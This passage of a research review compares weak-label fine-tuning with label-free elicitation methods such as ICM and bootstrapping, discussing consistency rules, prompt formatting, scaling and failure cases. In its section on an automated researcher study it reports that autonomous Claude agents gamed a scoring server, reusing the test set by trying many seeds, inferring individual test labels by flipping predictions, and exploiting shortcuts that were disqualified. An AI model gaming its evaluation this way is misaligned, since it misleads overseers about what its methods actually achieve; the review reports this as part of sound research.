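- **Bootstrapping on confident predictions.** Do the same, but choose the examples only from the 64 most confident True and 64 most confident False predictions in each batch of 512.
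- **Iterative fine-tuning.** Label 512 training examples with one of the other methods, fine-tune the model on them, and use the updated model to label the next 512. After three passes through the training set, test the model zero-shot.

Consistency helps because it replaces two separate judgements with a comparison. Suppose the model gives "A is better than B" a truth score of 1.2 and the reverse a score of 0.4. Judged separately, both would be labelled True, even though they contradict each other. The consistency rule labels only the first True, because its score is higher, and this cancels the model's general bias towards "True". The method enforces consistency only on the training labels, because someone with a new question may not have several candidate answers to compare.

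### How much of the gap each one closes

Shrivastava and colleagues report how much of the gap to golden-label performance each method closes. For prompting, the gap is between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of a long prompt with golden labels. For fine-tuning, it is between the model before fine-tuning and the model fine-tuned on golden labels. Unlike PGR, this measure uses the strong model's performance without labels as its baseline. The ranges below show the variation between datasets.

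| Method | Share of the prompting gap | Share of the fine-tuning gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, prompting with a single randomly labeled example came within 1 point of few-shot prompting with golden labels. The prompt apparently had to show the model little more than the form of the task.

On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy roughly 10 points above zero-shot, to about 61% with four examples, and adding more examples didn't help. Golden labels reached about 68% with 16 examples. Closing the remaining gap of about 7 points required correct labels, but bootstrapping closed most of it without human labels. Bootstrapping took at least two rounds to help much on GSM8K, whereas on TruthfulQA each round brought the model closer to golden few-shot accuracy.

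On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with consistency enforced nearly matched fine-tuning on golden labels. This method uses only an instruction, the model's own guesses and a rule about contradictions, so the result supports claim (b) for those two tasks at this training size. The method fell short on TruthfulQA.

Selecting confident predictions added little. On TruthfulQA, the most confident quarter of the zero-shot predictions was much more accurate than average. Using only that quarter helped after one round, but the advantage over ordinary bootstrapping was small after further rounds. More rounds or longer prompts gained 1 or 2 points at most.

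On the author-gender task, the model did significantly worse with random labels than zero-shot. Its zero-shot accuracy was already about 75%, so it probably had little to learn about the task's format, and random labels were misleading evidence about the answers. One round of bootstrapping was enough to match golden few-shot prompting.

The 75% zero-shot accuracy also weakens one of the ICM paper's claims. Wen and colleagues presented author gender as a case where ICM elicits an ability far beyond that of people, and their zero-shot accuracy was about 65%. Shrivastava and colleagues got 10 points more, perhaps partly because of a different prompt format. Their plain instruction beat the human annotators by about 15 points and came within 3 points of the ceiling, a golden many-shot accuracy of about 78%.

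### Mutual predictability without the score

Bootstrapped labels tend to be mutually predictable even without the mutual-predictability score, because each one is the model's prediction given other labels, as Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments show that these tasks don't need ICM's explicit search, but they don't show that coherence among the labels is unimportant.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, whose lead author, Tianyi Qiu, also worked on the January experiments, explains the overlap mathematically. For three labels, its measure of coherence is

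log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂)

and mutual predictability is

log P(y₁ | y₂, y₃) + log P(y₂ | y₁, y₃) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂)

The coherence measure has the model predict each label only from the earlier ones, as a bootstrap does when it adds one answer at a time. The paper proves that such a bootstrap produces sets of answers with roughly the probabilities that the coherence measure assigns them. The proof assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of language models. The approximation also gets worse when the aim is the single most coherent set, which ICM tries to find.

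The two measures can disagree about labels that swap true and false. Suppose the labels on two questions must be either both right or both wrong, and in this made-up example the model gives the right pair a probability of 0.9 and the wrong pair 0.1. Given either label, the model is certain of the other, so mutual predictability is 0, the best possible score, for both pairs. Coherence, with logarithms to base 2, is −0.15 for the right pair and −3.32 for the wrong one. Coherence takes less computation and, in this idealized case, is also the better measure, because it accounts for how plausible the first label is on its own.

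Shrivastava and colleagues also fitted a linear probe with an objective modelled on mutual predictability. It did about as well as CCS on several simple datasets and often came close to a supervised probe. They think both objectives mainly reward a wide separation between the two groups of answers.

### Fifteen times more data

The results above come from training sets of about 2,000 examples, the size Wen and colleagues used. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 30,000. Fine-tuning on golden labels gained about 10 points. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

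The collapse happened when the model kept generating new labels as it trained, so its mistakes could reinforce one another. Labelling everything once, before training, prevented the collapse. But fixed labels from consistent zero-shot predictions did significantly worse on small training sets than labels the model kept updating. Fixed labels from random few-shot prompting or bootstrapping did no better on large training sets than on small ones.

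We should expect the plateau if these methods only draw out what the model already knows. Suppose the model's own labels are 75% accurate. About 7,500 labels in a set of 30,000 are then wrong, and training on them won't correct the model because it already tends to make those errors. Golden labels differ from the model's on those 7,500 examples, and the model can learn from each one.

A larger training set also changes how a label-free score compares with golden labels. On GSM8K, ICM closed about 96% of the accuracy gap between a zero-shot prompt and golden labels. If more data raised the golden-label accuracy by 10 points and left ICM's unchanged, ICM's share would fall to about 72%.

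Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size, so it might not level off as the simpler methods did. The closest evidence comes from the fine-tuning variant of ICM, whose reward models improved with more data, though only up to 5,000 unlabelled pairs. Wen and colleagues expected the gains to continue, since unlabelled data is practically unlimited. The plateau in the simpler methods makes that less likely, although the models and tasks were different. Neither team tried 30,000 labels from a weaker model, which might have provided some of the 10 points that golden labels added.

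### Answers leaking through TruthfulQA's consistency rule

The ICM paper describes its consistency rule for TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments used a different rule, under which two answers to the same question must get the same predicted label if their golden labels match and opposite labels if they don't. This rule doesn't reveal which answers are true, but it does give the algorithm information from the answer key.

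Their example is the question "What is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government?" The dataset contains the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of them false. The four answers could be labelled in 16 ways if judged separately, but the rule allows only two, all true or all false. Three of the cities are national capitals, so a model can easily reject those answers, and the rule then makes Saint Petersburg false too, even if the model was unsure about it. The four answers also can't all be true, because only one city can be the biggest. An all-true group may therefore be harder to predict from other labels, which would push ICM towards the right answer.

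The leak probably doesn't explain most of ICM's score on TruthfulQA, since ICM lost little accuracy there without the rule. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to compare their results with the ICM paper's, so their own consistency-based scores on TruthfulQA may also be too high. The rules for Alpaca and GSM8K don't use the answer key, but the GSM8K rule has a smaller fault. It treats all solutions with the same final number as equally correct, while the golden labels also depend on the intermediate steps.

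### A space at the end of the prompt

The prompts in the ICM code ended with a space, but Llama's tokenizer usually encodes a word and the space before it as a single token. Llama continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with a space at the end of the prompt it continued with "1300KM from Spain". In ordinary text, a separate space token comes before a number more often than before a word, so the most probable continuations after the zero-shot prompts were mostly numbers.

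Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and random few-shot accuracy by more. Part of the gap that ICM appeared to close therefore came from the prompt's formatting, and a study that compares weak labels with a badly formatted zero-shot prompt would overstate what the labels add. Shrivastava and colleagues ran their own simpler methods with the corrected prompt but took ICM's scores from the original paper, so ICM might have done better with the same correction.

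### Reproducing ICM, and what it costs

Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't rerun ICM with the corrected prompt because they couldn't reproduce its results. They ran the official code on Alpaca and author gender, using settings the ICM team confirmed were those in the paper. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65%, then drifted down to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would have given better labels, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

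ICM is also slow, because each pass of the search needs one run of the model for every example labelled so far. Labelling n examples therefore takes at least 1 + 2 + … + n runs, or about n²/2:

| Examples | Minimum runs of the model |
|---|---|
| 256 | about 33,000 |
| 2,560 | about 3.3 million |
| 30,000 | about 450 million |

The true figures are higher because the search considers each example more than once on average. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama on four of Nvidia's H200 chips, the search took hours on 256 examples. Bootstrapping up to 128-example prompts labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, and stopping at 32-example prompts took a few minutes. Bootstrapping time grows in proportion to the number of examples, so ten times the data takes about ten times as long, compared with a hundred times as long for ICM. Alizadeh and colleagues say they used only 2,024 of the 1.7 million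 moral judgements in one of their datasets because ICM takes so much compute.

Their results, and those of Mahbub and colleagues, show that ICM can work on other tasks. Mahbub's team, which includes ICM co-author Shi Feng, ran each search from several random starting points and kept the labels with the highest score. This needs no correct answers and may protect against collapses like the one on Alpaca. But neither study compared ICM with random labels or bootstrapping, so they don't show that its search is necessary. *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025) describes a community reimplementation that used ICM's labels to train small models. It reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter model improved from 63.2 to 66.0 on a set of mathematics problems, but it doesn't report how accurate the labels were.

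The revised ICM paper doesn't compare ICM with bootstrapping either. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested methods including bootstrapping, but not ICM, on harder datasets. They noted that bootstrapping often produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

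## Weak-label fine-tuning and label-free methods compared

The ICM studies compared a model's own labels with golden labels, people's labels, or a more capable model's labels. None also trained the same model on a weaker model's labels, the comparison that claims (b) and (c) need. Several studies come close, though most leave out one of the conditions.

### Fine-tuning on weak labels alone

In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the GPT-4 family directly on weak labels, which they call naive fine-tuning. The results depended heavily on the kind of task:

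- **Language tasks.** Students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when their pretraining had used many orders of magnitude more compute than the supervisor's. The largest students often recovered more than 50%. PGR rose with the size of both models.
- **Chess puzzles.** PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. With the supervisor held fixed, larger students recovered less.
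- **Reward modelling.** Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on ChatGPT's preference data, and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues leave open why language tasks and reward modelling differ. The prior may explain part of it. Ordinary text contains a lot of evidence about whether an answer to a science question is correct, but much less about which of two replies OpenAI's raters would choose. If the strong model learns something about those raters from the golden labels, the ceiling rises and PGR falls.

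One of their remedies for reward modelling used no extra labels. Before fine-tuning the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of both good and bad replies in the preference data, without showing it which ones people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. However, people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the text may have given the student a little information about good answers.

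When a student trained on weak labels was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on golden labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires golden labels, so this isn't a usable method. We'd expect this pattern if the student mostly learns which task is meant from the early labels and mostly learns the supervisor's errors from the later ones.

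### A loss that lets the student disagree

Burns and colleagues write the confidence loss as

L = CE( f(x), (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x) )

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, f_w(x) is the weak label, and f̂(x) is f(x) rounded to 0 or 1. The cross-entropy, CE, is smallest when f(x) equals the target to the right of the comma. The rounding threshold is set for each batch so that exactly half the examples round to 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

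Suppose the weak label is 0.7 and the student predicts 0.2, which rounds to 0. At the start of training, the target is 0.7. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so the loss now pushes the student to become slightly more confident in its own answer.

At that setting a weak label can shift the target by at most 0.25, which is not enough to move it across 0.5. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. After that, every target is on the same side of 0.5 as the student's own rounded answer, and a weak label affects only how confident the target is.

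This loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Burns and colleagues say that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it, so the size of the improvement depends on the supervisor. The loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students and sometimes lowered accuracy when the supervisor and student were close in size.

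Most of the target comes from the student, so the confidence loss mixes weak supervision with self-training. Setting α to 1 from the start would remove the weak labels and show how much they contribute, but Burns and colleagues instead compare the loss with naive fine-tuning. The moving threshold also adds a small piece of outside information, that half the answers are yes. The threshold made little difference for most pairs of models, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

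### Shared mistakes

A student that answered every question correctly would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor on 70% of questions. If the two agree more often than that, they must share some mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that, after naive fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in all three domains, which counts against claim (a).

Larger students reproduced fewer of the weak supervisor's errors, although they had more capacity to memorise them. The confidence loss reduced these errors further. In a few settings, the student's predictions matched the ground-truth labels more often than they matched the weak labels it was trained on.

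The students may not have copied all of these shared mistakes from their supervisors. Both had the same general architecture and pretraining data, so they might make some of the same mistakes independently. Larger models also make fewer mistakes of every kind, which would reduce the overlap even if no student copied anything. Counting how many of the supervisor's errors the student makes before fine-tuning would give a baseline for how many it picks up from the labels.

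### What weak labels do to the activations

Burns and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on weak labels makes the right answer easier to read from a model's activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe fitted to the base model with ground-truth labels averaged 72% accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model on ground-truth labels averaged 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then fitted a probe with ground-truth labels, the probe averaged 78%. It closed 60% of the gap between the other two results and was clearly more accurate than the weakly supervised student's own answers.

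So the weak labels had reorganised the activations around the correct answers, even though many of the labels were wrong. A student can represent the right answer more clearly than its outputs suggest, and naive fine-tuning loses some performance in the last step from activations to answers. The experiment doesn't show that the labels had to come from a supervisor. Fine-tuning on the model's own guesses might reorganise the activations just as well, but nobody fitted a probe after that kind of training to check.

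### Students that did better before training

Some chess students trained on weak labels fell below their zero-shot accuracy, and Burns and colleagues saw a similar result when students trained on correct labels for easy puzzles only. This training improved average accuracy over zero-shot, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above the students did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. A supervisor that can label only easy cases may therefore add nothing on hard ones, even if its labels are all correct.

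*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* uses the strong model before fine-tuning as its main baseline, and argues that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only when training on weak labels beats that baseline. The strong models, or students, were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The mathematics tests were GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The researchers fine-tuned three small models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B) on correct solutions, then had each one write solutions for the students to learn from.

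With all three supervisors, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better on either test than it had before fine-tuning, and it often did substantially worse. This is good evidence for claim (c) on these tasks, but the choice of students matters, because both were chat models that OpenAI had already trained on human feedback. They could lay out a solution to a word problem before seeing the weak solutions, so they had little to learn from them except mistakes. A base model would have had more to learn.

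The researchers' remedy, refinement, uses weak labels only in a prompt:

1. Put a few weakly labelled examples in a prompt, followed by a new question.
2. Have the untrained strong model write its own answer.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on many such answers.

Fine-tuning on refined answers raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's mathematics scores above those of the original model. GPT-4o-mini did better when fine-tuned on refined answers than on raw ones, but little better than without fine-tuning.

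Their theory explains why copying fails. They treat the strong model as a mixture of "concepts", such as answering plainly or answering as a pirate, and the task as picking out one of them. If the weak supervisor is biased, the expected squared error of naive fine-tuning is at least

(1/(1+η))² · ε_weak² + (η/(1+η))² · ε_strong²

where ε_weak² is the squared bias of the supervisor, ε_strong² is that of the untrained strong model, and η measures how firmly training holds the student to its starting point. At η = 0 the student inherits the supervisor's whole squared bias. At η = 1 it keeps a quarter of each. No value of η removes both terms, and neither do more labels.

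Under refinement, the error shrinks as the number of refined answers grows, and the chance of picking the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of weak examples in the prompt. A worse supervisor slows this decrease but doesn't stop it. The proof assumes that the strong model already contains the right concept, so it shows what follows if claim (a) is true but isn't evidence for that claim.

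An experiment with a pirate persona separates what weak labels teach from what the student already knows. The researchers had small models answer questions in pirate style, trained GPT-4o-mini on the answers, and had GPT-4o grade the results from 1 to 10. These are the scores on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor:

| Training method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
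| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Llama trains GPT-3.5-Turbo, which trains GPT-4o-mini | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak answer and the student's own answer to each question | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The last row shows a substitute for the confidence loss, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't allow. Adding the student's own answers preserved the content but removed most of the style. In this experiment, the style came from the weak labels and the facts from the prior. But the small models talked like pirates only because the researchers' prompt told them to, and the researchers withheld that instruction from the GPT models. Giving them that one sentence might have had the same effect as all the weak labels, as claim (b) predicts.

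In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote short biographies of famous women in 52 male-dominated jobs and then inserted factual errors. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on the faulty biographies lowered its accuracy score from 8.97 to 7.80 out of 10. When the model corrected the biographies and was fine-tuned on its corrections, it scored 9.03. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 8.76 to 6.81 after fine-tuning on the faulty biographies and was 8.77 after fine-tuning on its own corrections.

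The weak labels did transmit the intended preference. Before training, 71% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's stories about people in these jobs had a woman as the subject. The share rose to 100% after training on the faulty biographies and 96% after training on the corrected ones. The accuracy test covered the same 52 women, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from the model repeating specific falsehoods from its training data. The drop is weaker evidence of how weak labels affect facts they don't mention.

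### Weak labels only where the student is unsure

If copying does the harm, a student could use weak labels only on questions it can't answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in November 2025, tests this with Qwen-14B as the student:

1. Train the student to predict whether its own answer to a question is right. The researchers call this probability P(IK), for "I know".
2. For each question in the task, use the student's own answer as the label if P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise, use the weak label.
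3. Adjust each weak label slightly, keeping 90% of its value and taking the other 10% from the labels of similar questions.
4. Fine-tune the student on the combined labels.

The table gives test accuracy in percent on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and everyday situations (CosmosQA).

| Supervisor | Task | Supervisor alone | Naive fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective | Ceiling |
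|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.70 | 77.90 | 82.20 | 83.30 | 93.40 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.91 | 65.89 | 62.22 | 68.64 | 89.91 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.17 | 71.99 | 73.37 | 75.11 | 89.72 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.80 | 88.10 | 89.50 | 90.60 | 93.40 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.92 | 80.85 | 82.53 | 83.39 | 89.91 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.13 | 81.37 | 81.34 | 83.85 | 89.72 |

The selective method performed best in every row. The confidence loss was less reliable than it had been with GPT-4, and on BoolQ it produced a student that did worse than its GPT-2 supervisor. A student benefits from overruling weak labels only if it is usually right when it does so.

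The selective method isn't label-free, because step 1 needs golden labels. The researchers took them from ARC, a set of school science questions, and trained on ARC alongside the main task. To measure the effect of ARC training without selection, they ran a control in which the student learned to predict P(IK) on ARC but used weak labels for every question in the main task. With Qwen-1.8B supervising, the full method gained about 2.5 points over naive fine-tuning on each dataset. The control gained 1.88 points on SciQ (about three-quarters of the full method's gain), 1.71 on BoolQ (about two-thirds) and 0.90 on CosmosQA (a little over a third).

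The main comparison also lacks a student trained only on its own answers. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the weak labels on the uncertain questions helped or whether confident guesses would have worked as well.

P(IK) transfers well only to some tasks. The researchers measured it with AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong (0.5 is chance). When P(IK) was trained on ARC, its AUROC was 0.89 on SciQ, 0.79 on BoolQ and 0.80 on CosmosQA, but 0.64 on a harder set of common-sense puzzles and 0.48 on GSM8K. On mathematics problems, a student using P(IK) to decide when to trust its supervisor would in effect be choosing at random.

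### An automated search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), whose first author also led the ICM paper, tests more methods on one student model than any of the studies above. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. The tasks were to judge which of two chat replies is better, whether a mathematics solution is correct and whether a program is correct. Each test set included examples unlike the training data, such as problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

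They set up five baselines by hand:

- a zero-shot prompt that Anthropic had refined for its own base models;
- fine-tuning on weak labels;
- fine-tuning on only the most confident weak labels;
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the student's zero-shot answers;
- critic training, in which reinforcement learning teaches the student to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge.

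Most of the baselines reached a PGR of only about 0.2. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning the four baselines that involve training, and the best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. With these small models, neither weak labels nor the student's own guesses recovered as much as a quarter of the performance gap on chat.

Next, they gave the problem to nine autonomous agents, each a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They couldn't see the golden labels but could submit predictions to a server and get back a PGR. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat.

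The write-up doesn't set out the 0.97 method step by step, but it gives pseudocode for five others:

| Method | PGR on chat | What the weak labels supply | What the student supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Training targets, and which end of the CCS direction means "better" | A CCS probe that weights the examples, then further training without labels |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Noisy evidence about each answer | A prior from its own zero-shot answers |
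| Overlap density | 0.75 | All the training targets | A score for choosing which half of the examples to keep |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | All the training targets, and their order | Nothing beyond its pretraining |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Targets for a first round of training | Revised labels, and a measure of which examples it can learn |

The CCS method relies most on the student. The weak labels determine the probe's direction, because most of them are right. The method then gives little weight to examples where the probe and the weak label disagree. After one training pass, it makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make the student's answers more confident, and more consistent when the two replies swap places. This last stage uses no labels.

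The EM posterior method shows how the two signals can combine on a single example. Suppose the student's zero-shot answers give reply A a 30% chance of being better, while the weak label favours A. Suppose also that, on examples like this one, the weak supervisor picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it isn't. (The numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better becomes

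(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.49 ≈ 0.43

The weak label raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.43, which is still below 0.5. If the supervisor picked A equally often whether A was right or wrong, the estimate would stay at 0.30. The method estimates the supervisor's error rates from the data, trains the student on the combined labels, and repeats the process with the improved student.

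The MDL curriculum is the hardest result to reconcile with claim (b). It trains first on the half of the examples where the weak supervisor is most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It uses no predictions from the student, yet it scored about three times as high as the best human-tuned method. Burns and colleagues found that keeping only confident weak labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%, so the order of training may matter more than the filtering.

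These scores are inflated, however, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so could use the test set as a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others worked out individual test labels by flipping one prediction at a time and checking how the PGR changed. Capping the number of submissions suppressed this only when the cap was very low.

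### Shortcuts, transfer and a production trial

On mathematics and coding, the agents found methods that ignored the weak labels and the student's knowledge. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the right one, so they could mark it correct without using a model. For code, they wrote tests and ran the programs. They also grouped programs by which model had probably written them and learned which groups contained more errors. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Because of these shortcuts, Wen and colleagues had the agents develop their methods on chat and used the other two tasks only to test whether the methods transferred.

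Anthropic reports results for two of the methods. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still double the human-tuned baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which are much weaker on code. These transfer scores are better evidence than the 0.97 because the researchers allowed changes only to settings such as the learning rate, not to the methods themselves.

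Wen and colleagues also tried the EM posterior method on a chat preference dataset with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the study identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. The best configuration improved accuracy on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. When the student, a base model, had to choose between two replies in a single token, its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they elicited the model's judgement badly, since they didn't try letting it reason before choosing.

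### Results side by side

In the table, "mixed" covers any method that combines weak labels with the student's own predictions or with unlabelled text. A dash means the study didn't run that condition. The last row comes from the ICM experiments, where the weak labels were one person's opinions.

| Task and student | Weak labels | Label-free | Mixed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, largest GPT-4-family student, smallest supervisor | PGR about 25% | – | PGR nearly 80% | Mixed |
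| ChatGPT preference data, GPT-4 family | PGR about 10% | – | PGR 10 to 20 points higher | Mixed |
| Chess puzzles, GPT-4 family, much weaker supervisors | Below zero-shot in some cases | Zero-shot prompt | – | Label-free in those cases |
| GSM8K and MATH, GPT-3.5-Turbo | No better than untrained, often much worse | Untrained model | Above untrained | Mixed |
| Accuracy of biographies, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7.80 | 8.97 | 9.03 | Mixed, by 0.06 |
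| Share of stories about women, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 71% | 96% | Weak labels |
| SciQ, Qwen-14B with Qwen-1.8B supervising | 88.10% | – | 90.60% | Mixed |
| BoolQ, same models | 80.85% | – | 83.39% | Mixed |
| CosmosQA, same models | 81.37% | – | 83.85% | Mixed |
| Chat preference, Qwen3-4B | PGR 0.68 (agents) | PGR at most 0.23 (tuned by people) | PGR 0.93 (agents) | Mixed |
| Alpaca, Llama 3.1 70B | 65.5% | 68.0% | – | Label-free |

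## Where label-free methods fail

ICM's labels outperformed human labels on Alpaca, probably because the model already largely shared the test-set judges' idea of a good reply. But researchers have built datasets on which the model goes wrong by relying on its own idea of the task. This can happen when the model has no reason to think of the intended concept, when a different concept stands out more, when nearly all the training examples are of one kind, or when some questions have no right answer.

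### Preferences that the model can't guess

Wen and colleagues ran ICM with the 70-billion-parameter Llama on pairs of poems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. They gave the model no indication that it should prefer the poem that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

A better search wouldn't have helped. Suppose a second person always prefers the poem without the sun. ICM would get the same poems, prompt and consistency rule for both people, so apart from random variation it would produce the same labels. If those labels match the first person's taste on 70% of pairs, they match the second person's on 30%. The two accuracies average 50% whatever the labels are. The same argument applies to CCS, bootstrapping and any other procedure that gets no information about the person's taste.

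*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives an example in which a coherence search settles on a preference most people don't share. Suppose a model believes that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use mayonnaise and split evenly by whether they put mustard on burgers and whether they put ketchup on fries, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 17.5%. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent answer. It is wrong about both foods for someone who likes mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, and a more thorough search is only more likely to return it. A single label, mustard on the burger, rules out mayonnaise and leaves ketchup and something else equally likely on the fries.

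The paper also proves a bound on how many labels will correct a prior. Suppose the right answers to a set of questions have a joint probability of 2⁻ᵏ under the model. A learner sees N randomly chosen correct labels and picks the answers that best balance fitting those labels against being probable under the model. With the paper's constants filled in, there is a 95% chance that its accuracy is at least

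1 − √((4k + 11.5) / N)

Guaranteeing 90% accuracy takes about N = 400k + 1,150 labels, so the requirement grows by 400 labels each time the probability of the right answers halves. This is a worst case, and a handful of labels would probably be enough for the sun poems. The bound gives no guarantee of accuracy without labels.

A real task can resemble the poems if the pretraining text contains little about the people concerned. On average, ICM's examples predicted national opinions as well as true survey answers did. But when Mahbub and colleagues broke the results down by country, they found that ICM did much better than a zero-shot prompt for Turkey and Jordan, not significantly better for Nigeria or Russia, and worse for Brazil. Among American political groups, predictions improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. Independents may agree with one another less, leaving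 the model less of a shared pattern to find.

### Concepts that stand out more than the wanted one

One sentence about the sun would probably have solved the poem task. A clear description doesn't always work, though, because the data may contain a feature that is more salient to the model than the one described in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues had shown this for CCS and similar probes, using random words and Alice's opinions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested more methods on more realistic data. It is the full paper on the study that tried bootstrapping on harder datasets.

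The experiments compared three kinds of prompts (zero-shot, random-label and bootstrapped) with three kinds of probes (CCS, PCA and random). They also included easy-to-hard generalization, which uses labels. It fits a probe to true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applies the probe to the harder task. In every case the model judged statements without reasoning first.

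One dataset paired a correct and an incorrect GSM8K solution and asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama whether the first was more correct than the second. The researchers then added a cue to one solution, chosen at random:

| Cue | What they changed | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt reports that a professor gave the same final answer as this solution | A fall of more than 10 points |
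| Punctuation | This solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Tense | This solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the professor did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three cues. They did not measure salience separately, so the explanation partly restates the result. Unlike the other cues, the professor's answer is also evidence about the correct answer. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, so following one is reasonable when a model is uncertain about the arithmetic. This professor is right only half the time, which a few labelled examples would have revealed.

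A commenter on Wen and colleagues' forum post about ICM had singled out this kind of case. Their enthusiasm for the method depended on how well it would perform when a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

The other two datasets needed no artificial cues. LIAR contains statements that the fact-checking website PolitiFact has rated, with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of many PCA probes still gave answers that matched political leaning better.

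Civil Comments contains readers' comments from news sites. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced answers that tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

These results matter for claim (b), that weak labels add nothing once a prompt has named the task. The LIAR prompt asks whether a claim is "factually correct", yet most methods did a different task. A reader who reimplemented ICM had commented on the same forum post that much of its performance seemed to come from the words naming each concept, such as "truthfulness". On LIAR, naming the concept wasn't enough. Part of the difficulty may be that an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't know whether an obscure campaign claim is true, while the claim's political leaning is usually plain from its wording.

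### Training sets with little or no variety

Benchmarks tend to have similar numbers of true and false claims, but someone searching a company's logs for malicious commands will find almost none, and their training set may contain none. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain in a forum post why this imbalance should hurt probes that use the normalization from CCS, which averages the Yes and No versions separately.

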